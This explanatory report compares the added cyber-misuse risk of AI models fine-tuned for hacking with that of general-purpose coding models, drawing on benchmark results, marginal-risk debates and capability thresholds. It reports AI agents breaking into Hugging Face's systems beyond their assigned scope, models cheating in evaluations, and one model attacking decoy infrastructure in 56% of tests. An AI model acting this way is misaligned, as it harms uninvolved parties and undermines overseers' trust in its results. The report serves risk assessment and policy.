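# Cyber-misuse risk of AI models trained for hacking, compared with general-purpose coding models

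## What is being compared, and what marginal risk means

Language models that write software can also find faults in it, and the stronger ones can turn those faults into working attacks. Most of these models are general-purpose, trained for many tasks including coding. A few are specialised models, which received further training for offensive security work (testing systems by attacking them). OpenAI released four specialised models between April and November 2026, each at first only to users it had vetted. How much danger specialised models add depends heavily on the alternative they are compared with, and writers on the subject don't all use the same one.

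### Flaws, exploits and safeguards

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is working code, or a series of actions, that uses the flaw to do something the owner did not permit, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to prepare.

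Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing software and attacking it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to study the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. They found and confirmed two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined, then told Google, which issued a fix. A criminal would have done the same work up to the point of telling Google. Even a finished exploit has honest uses, since a security team may need one to check that its patch works. Such abilities are called dual-use, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) concludes that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

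Two kinds of restraint can keep a capable model from helping a user with bad intentions. A refusal is when the model itself declines a request because of its training. System-level safeguards are separate filters and monitors that block, reroute or flag requests and outputs. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates both with a request for a demonstration exploit of an already published flaw. An ordinary user might get a notice that the system had flagged the chat, or the request might reach the model, which would decline and offer a version checker and some detection rules instead.

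A developer can switch off the filters for a chosen customer, but refusals are part of the model itself, and removing them usually takes more training. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, still refused some security requests after its filters were turned off. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning can increase a model's skill or reduce its refusals, and often does both.

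### Three things called a hacking model

People use the term "hacking model" for three different things. The first is a model fine-tuned to be better at finding vulnerabilities or writing exploits. The second is a model fine-tuned to decline fewer security requests, with its ability left roughly unchanged. The third is a product sold on a criminal forum under a menacing name, whose underlying model has had neither kind of training. Training for skill raises what the best-placed user can achieve. Training against refusals does nothing for a person who already gets full cooperation from a general-purpose model, but it may help others a great deal. The relabelled product adds some convenience at most.

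OpenAI's four models are of more than one kind. GPT-5.4-Cyber, from April 2026, mainly refused less than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI described it as a variant of that model "trained to be cyber-permissive". Its one new ability was analyzing compiled programs without their source code. The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber comes closest to differing only in what it refuses. OpenAI wrote that it was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability beyond GPT-5.5", and advised most defenders to start with ordinary GPT-5.5. Less than seven weeks later, in June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to make it "both more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A test result for "GPT-5.5-Cyber" is therefore of little use without a date.

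For GPT-5.6-Cyber, its August model built on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI aimed from the start both to improve performance on several specialised tasks, including finding zero-days, and to reduce refusals. A comparison between the two models therefore measures the combined effect of both changes. If GPT-5.6-Cyber completes a task that GPT-5.6 Sol does not, the difference may come from greater capability or just from fewer refusals.

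GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November with an additional aim. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model that finds and validates exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope its users set. As background, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) describes an accident in July, when AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. A scope violation is an attack by an agent on a system that its user did not authorise as a target. Training against scope violations protects bystanders from a careless user's agent, but it probably does much less against misuse, because a malicious user chooses which targets to authorise.

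### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with a stated alternative, called the baseline. Uplift is the gain in a person's success, speed or reach from using the model. It is narrower than marginal risk and easier to test.

The concept of marginal risk entered AI policy through a debate over open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so the maker can't monitor their use or withdraw them. Some researchers wanted to restrict such models because of what criminals might do with them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) responded that researchers should measure how much open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. Showing that a model gives dangerous help proves little if a search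 engine gives the same help. The paper reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and found that for most of them, past studies had not clearly made that comparison.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, sets out the six steps of the analysis they proposed. The analyst first specifies the threat, then the risk that exists without the model, then the defences that exist without it. The analyst next presents evidence of added risk, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The steps on defence are easy to skip, but they matter a good deal in security because a new way of finding flaws adds less risk if defenders use it first.

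In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave automated vulnerability detection as a case where the marginal risk was low, based on evidence from earlier digital tools. They also expected the risk to change as models and defences changed. Their conclusion is now less reliable than their method, because models that find unknown flaws in a major browser are a different case from the models they considered.

Marginal risk also suits this subject because cyberattacks were common before language models existed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that where AI worsens an existing risk, it is usually better to set limits on the increase than on the total. The paper adds that analysts should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

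The estimated uplift from a specialised model depends on the baseline. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers succeed at a task in 10% of attempts with ordinary tools, 30% with a general-purpose model and 33% with a specialised one. The specialised model's uplift is 23 percentage points over ordinary tools but 3 over the general-purpose model. A worried commentator could therefore correctly call it more than three times as effective as ordinary tools, while its maker could correctly call it a tenth more effective than the general-purpose model.

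The 30% figure holds only if the general-purpose model cooperates. If it always refuses these attackers and they can't get around the refusals, their real alternative is ordinary tools, at 10%. If they then got hold of a specialised model, it would add the full 23 points, even though it is barely more skilled than the model that refused them. A specialised model that vetting keeps out of their reach adds nothing. The right baseline therefore varies from one attacker to the next, and a single figure for a model's marginal risk is nearly always an average over people in very different positions.

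### The rising baseline

Critics object that a baseline made of existing models rises with every release. In the same invented example, if each new model raised the attackers' success rate by 3 percentage points, the rate would reach 63% after ten releases, but reviewers would never see an increase of more than 3 points in a single review.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers do not consistently say which one they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the last one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can rise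 across the industry without anyone detecting it.

Competitors' models make the baseline even harder to define. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reported that by October 2025 at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that referred to risk relative to their rivals. Such a policy could let a company relax its safeguards once a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted a provision of this kind against Google DeepMind when it scored how well the company defines tolerable risk.

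The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* puts this more bluntly, comparing AI developers to laboratories doing dangerous virus research with poor security. In the comments, one reader supposes that with three to ten developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. A reply starts from three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. On those numbers, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 99.2%, compared with 96% if there were only two developers. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore only 3.2 percentage points, even though each has an 80% chance of causing a disaster on its own.

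The case for judging a release by its marginal risk is that withholding a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have prevents no harm and deprives defenders of a tool. Williams and colleagues call the general approach sensible, partly because the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate, but they object to using rivals' models as the baseline. Under OpenAI's policy, as they describe it, the company would lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. But to apply such a rule, a company has to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work, and it often lacks that information.

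The objection seems strongest where a small margin serves as permission to release. It has much less force where the question is what one extra round of training did, because the general-purpose model is then the experimental control. Even so, a second figure measured against a fixed baseline guards against a gradual rise in risk, and some analysts already use one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk in each attack scenario assuming that AI gives no one any advantage, then measures marginal risk from that baseline. Systematic comparison is still uncommon, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which also warns that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow once users have fine-tuned the model further.

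### High and Critical

OpenAI rates its models against two capability thresholds, High and Critical, rather than by their margin over one another. It set out these thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both concern severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (those deliberately strengthened against attack) or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI introduces these two ways with the word "including", so there could be others.

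A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but no human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in many "hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broadly stated goal. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

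OpenAI's framework does contain a fixed baseline. It tracks a category of risk only if the category involves an outcome that nobody could produce in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with existing tools, and it gives the tools available in 2021 as an example. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons also refers to 2021. The High threshold for cybersecurity gives no date and refers only to "existing bottlenecks", so it is unclear whether a bottleneck still counts if an earlier model has already removed it.

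The first model to reach Critical was a general-purpose one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, after the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. The company released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, though access to its most advanced cyber abilities was narrower. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised version, followed two months after that release with the same rating. OpenAI had also rated both models in the August pair, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, as High. A scale with only two levels is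 too coarse to show whatever the specialised training added in either case.

Other evidence is needed to estimate how much risk a specialised model adds. The added risk depends on how much better the model performs than a general-purpose one at the same task, with the same tools and budget, and on whether its skill comes from data that other people could gather to fine-tune their own model. It also depends on which requests the specialised model answers that a general-purpose model declines, who can use it, whether anyone monitors that use, and what people the developer turned away could use instead. Finally, it depends on how many of the extra successes in a test would become harmful break-ins, when defenders have been using the same models to look for the same flaws.

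## What general-purpose models can already do

General-purpose models became much better at hacking in 2026, which raised the level from which specialised training starts. In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at attacking software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for hacking, and attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to keep working on a long task without help).

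If models get better at hacking as they get better at programming, training a model specifically for hacking may add little. Judging this requires knowing how well general-purpose models can already hack, and their results vary considerably from test to test.

### What the tests measure

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from security competitions. The model has to break into a small program or system and retrieve a hidden string of text, so success is easy to check. The score is usually the share of tasks a model solves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has compared models on 70 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder.

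ExploitBench tests a later stage of an attack, turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can find new ones. ExploitGym also has an AI agent develop exploits. OpenAI describes the hardest ExploitGym tasks as "most difficult or impossible", so the highest achievable score may be below 100%. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

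FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security-testing company Irregular, can test the whole path from finding an unknown flaw to building a working attack. Each challenge gives the model real, current software or hardware and a fixed objective, such as running its own commands on the target. There are no planted flaws or expected routes. Some challenges require a new vulnerability, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic setup. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, open-ended challenges can't be scored in the same way as tests built around planted or documented flaws, so the company estimates each challenge's difficulty before the run and verifies success objectively afterwards.

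AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from first access to a final goal. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes and how many attempts reach the end, so a model can show progress on this range without finishing it.

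"Zero Energy" is AISI's hardest range so far. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no weak path put there for the model to find, and its network follows many of the practices that security professionals recommend.

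### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

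Mythos Preview did not keep its lead for long. On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an ordinary general-purpose release. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 needed under 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) that AISI thought might take an expert about 12 hours. It also completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news.

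These results are too close to rank the two models. The gap between them on the hardest tasks is 2.8 percentage points, smaller than the difference between the two published figures for Mythos Preview, and 3 successes in 10 against 2 in 10 is too small a difference to mean much. The comparison with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, is more informative. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, so one general upgrade added 19 points.

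Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models and that hacking skill was emerging from general progress in AI. Two companies reaching the same level within weeks fits that explanation, but it could also have happened because both had quietly trained on more security material. AISI tests finished models, and the scores don't show how a model acquired its skill, so the claim that the skill emerged by itself still rests mainly on Anthropic's word.

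Mythos Preview kept improving after April. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No earlier model had completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was much less clear. This difference matters for misuse because a criminal with a list of published but unpatched flaws benefits directly from a model that writes better exploits, and doesn't need help finding flaws.

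### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The next large step came in September with GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports work Irregular did with OpenAI, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests: FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench (long, multi-stage attacks) and the Atomic Challenges (short, well-defined tasks). The table also includes AISI's result on Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
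|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | none | none |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |
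| Zero Energy, completed runs | none solved | all 11 solved |

The share of FrontierCyber challenges solved rose from 15% to 38%. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels Irregular's staff assigned evidently don't match how difficult the challenges were for the models. The overall count is probably safer to use than the result for any one difficulty level.

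Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including in a widely used database system and on an up-to-date phone. Some of these were not complete attacks. For example, Irregular had switched off a common browser's sandbox, which confines a web page's code. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

The improvement appears much larger on Zero Energy, where Sol failed every run and Astra succeeded in all eleven. Part of the contrast arises because the test uses a single network. Eleven successes show that Astra solves that network reliably, not that it would solve eleven different ones. Sol was also a strong model, with the best result on The Last Ones in a comparison that included Claude Mythos 5. A model can therefore get the best result on a weakly defended network and still fail every time on a better defended one. If it is close to solving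 the second network, a modest gain in ability can turn every failure into a success.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, then solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Constantin gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The success rate was already at its maximum, so the improvement between the two models shows only in time and cost. AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

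AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three OpenAI models and says AISI expects to test other companies' models. It gives no basis for ranking Astra against newer rivals such as Claude Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### What a test without safeguards can show

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. Someone who asked the public model to break into a company's network would face filters and refusals that the testers did not, so the success rate on Zero Energy is closer to an upper limit on what that person could achieve. They would reach it only by getting around every restriction without reducing the quality of the model's output.

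However, this is the right condition for comparing skill, because it keeps most differences in willingness out of the scores. Some may remain, since GPT-5.6 Sol still refused some requests with its filters off. Refusals probably don't explain Sol's failure on Zero Energy, because a tendency to refuse should also have hurt its performance on The Last Ones, where it did well.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the range results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had earlier acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Irregular's results make this omission more important, because Astra barely improved on Sol in only one category, evasion, and that is the skill an attacker needs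 when someone is watching. The NCSC nevertheless took the result as a warning, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Cheating is another problem. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting a weakness in the test has shown skill, but not the skill the test was built to measure. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI placed decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. That makes Astra's scores somewhat easier to trust, at least on tests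 of this type.

### Memorised answers

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The benchmark uses known vulnerabilities, so the model might have read patches, bug reports or even published exploits for them during training, a problem researchers call contamination. It could then have reproduced an answer without being able to work one out.

OpenAI shared the concern and built a second version of the test from 20 newer high-severity flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, Chrome's engine for web-page code. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the 39.0% figure must average several attempts or include partial credit.

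Memorisation may not explain the whole 61-point drop. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and the two versions may award points differently. noze takes the drop only as a sign that the older test no longer measures the limits of the model's ability. A better test of memorisation would use old and new flaws matched for difficulty, or compare how far several models' scores fall between the two versions.

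Some of the evidence does not depend on the size of the drop. On the recent flaws, Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far less output. It also found two zero-days and used them in an attack. Nobody had published those, so Astra can't have memorised them. The perfect score is a poor measure of what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw, but its advantage over the previous generation holds on the recent flaws.

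OpenAI says the published Astra results reflect the access it gives to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and that an ordinary user of the default model would get less access.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI based its Critical rating for Astra on automated tests and on assessments led by security experts. In those assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an account with no privileges to full control.

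Irregular, by contrast, found that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The finding may not conflict with OpenAI's, because the two evaluations used different targets and OpenAI's experts may have given the model more help or more time. Any such help would matter for the rating, because the first condition for Critical rules out human intervention. OpenAI's summary of the threshold uses a looser phrase, "without a person guiding each step". The condition also requires success against many hardened systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system.

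Zero Energy is closer to the second condition, a complete attack given only a broad goal. Constantin reports that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at Critical. However, Zero Energy is still a simulation with no defenders. The Critical rating looks like a reasonable precaution, and the evidence for it was stronger in December than when OpenAI announced it in September.

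### How fast the baseline is rising

AISI tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. It calls this the model's time horizon. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow almost sixfold at the newer rate, compared with nearly threefold at the older one.

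The February figure predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI later reported that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. The figure is probably too slow for the spring of 2026, though two strong releases are little data for estimating a new trend.

The estimate also depends on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens on how much text a model could process in each attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and how quickly the most capable models appear to improve. An attacker with enough time and money could let a model run past the limit AISI used. The horizon also comes from AISI's narrow tasks, so a sixfold increase does not mean that a model can break into six times as many companies.

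### Whether training for hacking is redundant

This evidence doesn't show whether training for hacking adds a little or a lot. Anthropic's statement is about the high level one model reached without such training, not how much further the training would have taken it.

The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out unintended learning. Developers train general-purpose models on enormous amounts of public text and code, including bug reports, patches and accounts of old attacks, which can teach a model a lot about security. Mythos Preview's skill is therefore poor evidence that security data doesn't help, since its ordinary training may already have contained a good deal of it.

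A better argument that hacking-specific training is redundant is that general ability is the bottleneck. A long attack requires planning, recovering from mistakes and trying other routes, and the models that solved Zero Energy did so partly by running experiments and making their own tools. None of these skills is specific to hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports gains in mathematics, computer use and software engineering, as one would expect if hacking had improved as part of a broad improvement. On this view, more security training would have done little for Sol, because a lack of security knowledge was not what limited it.

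That may well be true of only some skills. Evasion hardly changed between Sol and Astra while nearly everything else improved, so general progress evidently doesn't improve every skill equally. With only 22 Atomic Challenges across three categories, that flat result could have several causes. Still, a skill that general progress has barely improved is the first place to look for a benefit from dedicated training.

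The room for improvement also differs between tests. Once a general-purpose model scores 100% on ExploitBench, a specialised model cannot score higher, even if it is much more capable. On FrontierCyber, Astra left 140 of the 226 challenges unsolved. If further training enabled a specialised version of Astra to solve a quarter of those, it would gain 35 challenges, one more than GPT-5.6 Sol solved in total.

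The gains in general-purpose models support the narrower claim that a specialised model's lead may not last. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained for hacking would have to solve 52 more FrontierCyber challenges than plain Sol to match plain Astra. But a developer can repeat the extra training on each new general-purpose model, as OpenAI did when it built GPT-6 Cyber on Astra, and this renews the specialised model's lead at a higher level of capability.

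## How much skill is added by training for hacking

The cleanest way to measure what security training adds is to compare a specialised model with the general-purpose model its developer started from. Both had the same earlier training, so any difference in their scores comes from the security training or from how the developer ran the tests. OpenAI has published three such comparisons, for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November. The specialised models were better at writing exploits, but the gains were uneven, and the general-purpose model did better on some tests.

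### GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.5

Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* compares the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised model, with ordinary GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. It also scored 69.8% against 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro, and 39.5% against 25.95% on the exploit-writing test ExploitGym. Claude Mythos 5, a general-purpose rival, scored 83.8% on CyberGym, so the extra training took OpenAI's model from 2 points behind it to about 2 points ahead.

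The extra training turned roughly one in five of GPT-5.5's failures into successes, with 21% on CyberGym and 18% on each of the other two benchmarks. The gains in percentage points vary more, from 3.8 to 13.55, because GPT-5.5 had much less left to gain on CyberGym than on ExploitGym. Some of the failures that became successes may have been refusals, since the June update made the model more permissive as well as more capable.

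### GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol

The August comparison is more mixed. OpenAI ran four tests of skill on GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each model won two.

GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and on an internal OpenAI test of finding zero-days. In the internal test, OpenAI gave each model the current release of an open-source project and asked for a demonstration exploit with the greatest possible impact, plus a technical write-up. The score depended on how severe the findings were, how accurately the model rated their severity, and how good the write-up was. OpenAI attributed the better result to the model's specialised training.

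Sol outscored GPT-5.6-Cyber on Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing, a test in which the model gets an open-ended instruction to look for flaws in a project that contains at least one known flaw. The model earns points for severe and usable findings, whether new or already known, for a working demonstration, and for a good report. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber lost because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. If so, the result matters to a company that has to act on the report but hardly matters to a criminal. That may not be the full explanation, because the zero-day test also gave credit for the write-up and GPT-5.6-Cyber won that test.

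The other test Sol won, ExploitBench, is harder to dismiss. The model must write a full exploit for a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI considers it harder than ExploitGym because more of the software's defences stay switched on and the agent gets less information about the flaw. The standard version allows 300 turns, and in each turn the model acts and reads the result. Sol scored higher within that limit and used fewer tokens to solve its tasks. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns, so GPT-5.6-Cyber had evidently failed some tasks because it ran out of turns, but it still did not overtake Sol.

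The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* interprets these results as showing that the model is better at the narrow offensive task but not uniformly better at the work around it. That fits the report-writing test but not ExploitBench, where writing the exploit is the whole task. A more cautious interpretation is that the gain was limited to particular tasks. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber improved on "some specialized cyber tasks that we directly trained for", and the improvement on ExploitGym didn't carry over to a harder test of much the same skill, at least within 300 turns.

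OpenAI also notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than Sol and so uses more tokens. The company ran every model at its highest publicly available reasoning level, which holds the setting constant but not the amount of computation. AISI has found that raising token limits changes how capable a model appears, so some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on ExploitGym may come from the longer reasoning. For someone paying by the token, the relevant comparison is exploits per dollar, because the money spent on GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra tokens could instead buy a second attempt with Sol.

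Customers' accounts don't settle how much skill the training added either. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for work that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. But he was comparing it with "earlier models" in general, so his statement doesn't establish that Sol would have failed at the same work.

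OpenAI rated both models High and judged the specialised gains too small to bring GPT-5.6-Cyber to Critical.

### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber in November as "a major leap in security research", but how large the leap looks depends on the model it is compared with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives its ExploitGym score as 48.5%, which is 16.4 points higher than the 32.1% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The gain is 6.1 points over Astra, the general-purpose model it is built on, which scored 42.4%.

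Irregular found no gain from training for hacking on FrontierCyber. GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges (31.3%) and Astra solved 96 (33.3%). The set had grown from 226 challenges since September, and the share Astra solved had fallen from 38%, so the added challenges were probably harder and the results from the two dates aren't directly comparable.

*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. Riley compares this with Irregular's view that the two models are broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber does better on long multi-step tasks. Both statements can be true, since a model that wins eight tests out of ten by a few points each would fit either description. Irregular's summary is more useful for estimating added risk, because the size of the margins matters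 more than the number of wins.

The exception for long tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did have an advantage, matters because a real intrusion is a long task. It is also evidence against the argument that security training is redundant because planning and recovering from mistakes are general skills. If performance on long tasks depended only on those skills, GPT-6 Cyber should have had no advantage.

But refusing less often could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model declines 2% of the steps in an attack and a single refusal ends the attempt. It would complete 98% of one-step tasks but only 36% of 50-step tasks. Training that removed those refusals would barely change its success rate on one-step tasks but would almost triple it on 50-step tasks, without adding any skill. The share of GPT-6 Cyber's advantage that comes from fewer refusals is unknown. A security team or a criminal would benefit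 from the advantage in either case, but someone who had already found a way past Astra's refusals would benefit only from a gain in skill.

Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, Riley reports, although both carry the Critical rating.

### Whether six challenges could be chance

A gap of six challenges out of 288 is small. If both models were equally good, each solving about 32% of challenges on average, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more, in either direction, about 60% of the time. This is a rough estimate that treats each challenge as an independent trial. The margin of error on the difference is about 7.6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with GPT-6 Cyber being anywhere from nearly 10 points worse than Astra to 5 or 6 points better. The upper end is close to the gain OpenAI measured on ExploitGym, so the two tests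 conflict less than they first appear to.

The rough check does not account for the fact that both models faced the same challenges. McNemar's test, a sharper test, uses only the challenges that one model solved and the other failed. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any given challenge in this group.

Astra solved six more tasks than GPT-6 Cyber, but whether this is evidence that Astra is better depends on how many tasks only one of the two models solved. If there were six such tasks and Astra solved them all, the probability of a split that one-sided between equally good models would be about 3%, which is below the usual 5% cut-off. With a split of seven to one, it would be 7%, and with 20 to 14, about 40%. By that standard, the gap counts as evidence that Astra is better only if GPT-6 Cyber solved nothing that Astra missed, which seems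 unlikely because OpenAI trained the two models differently.

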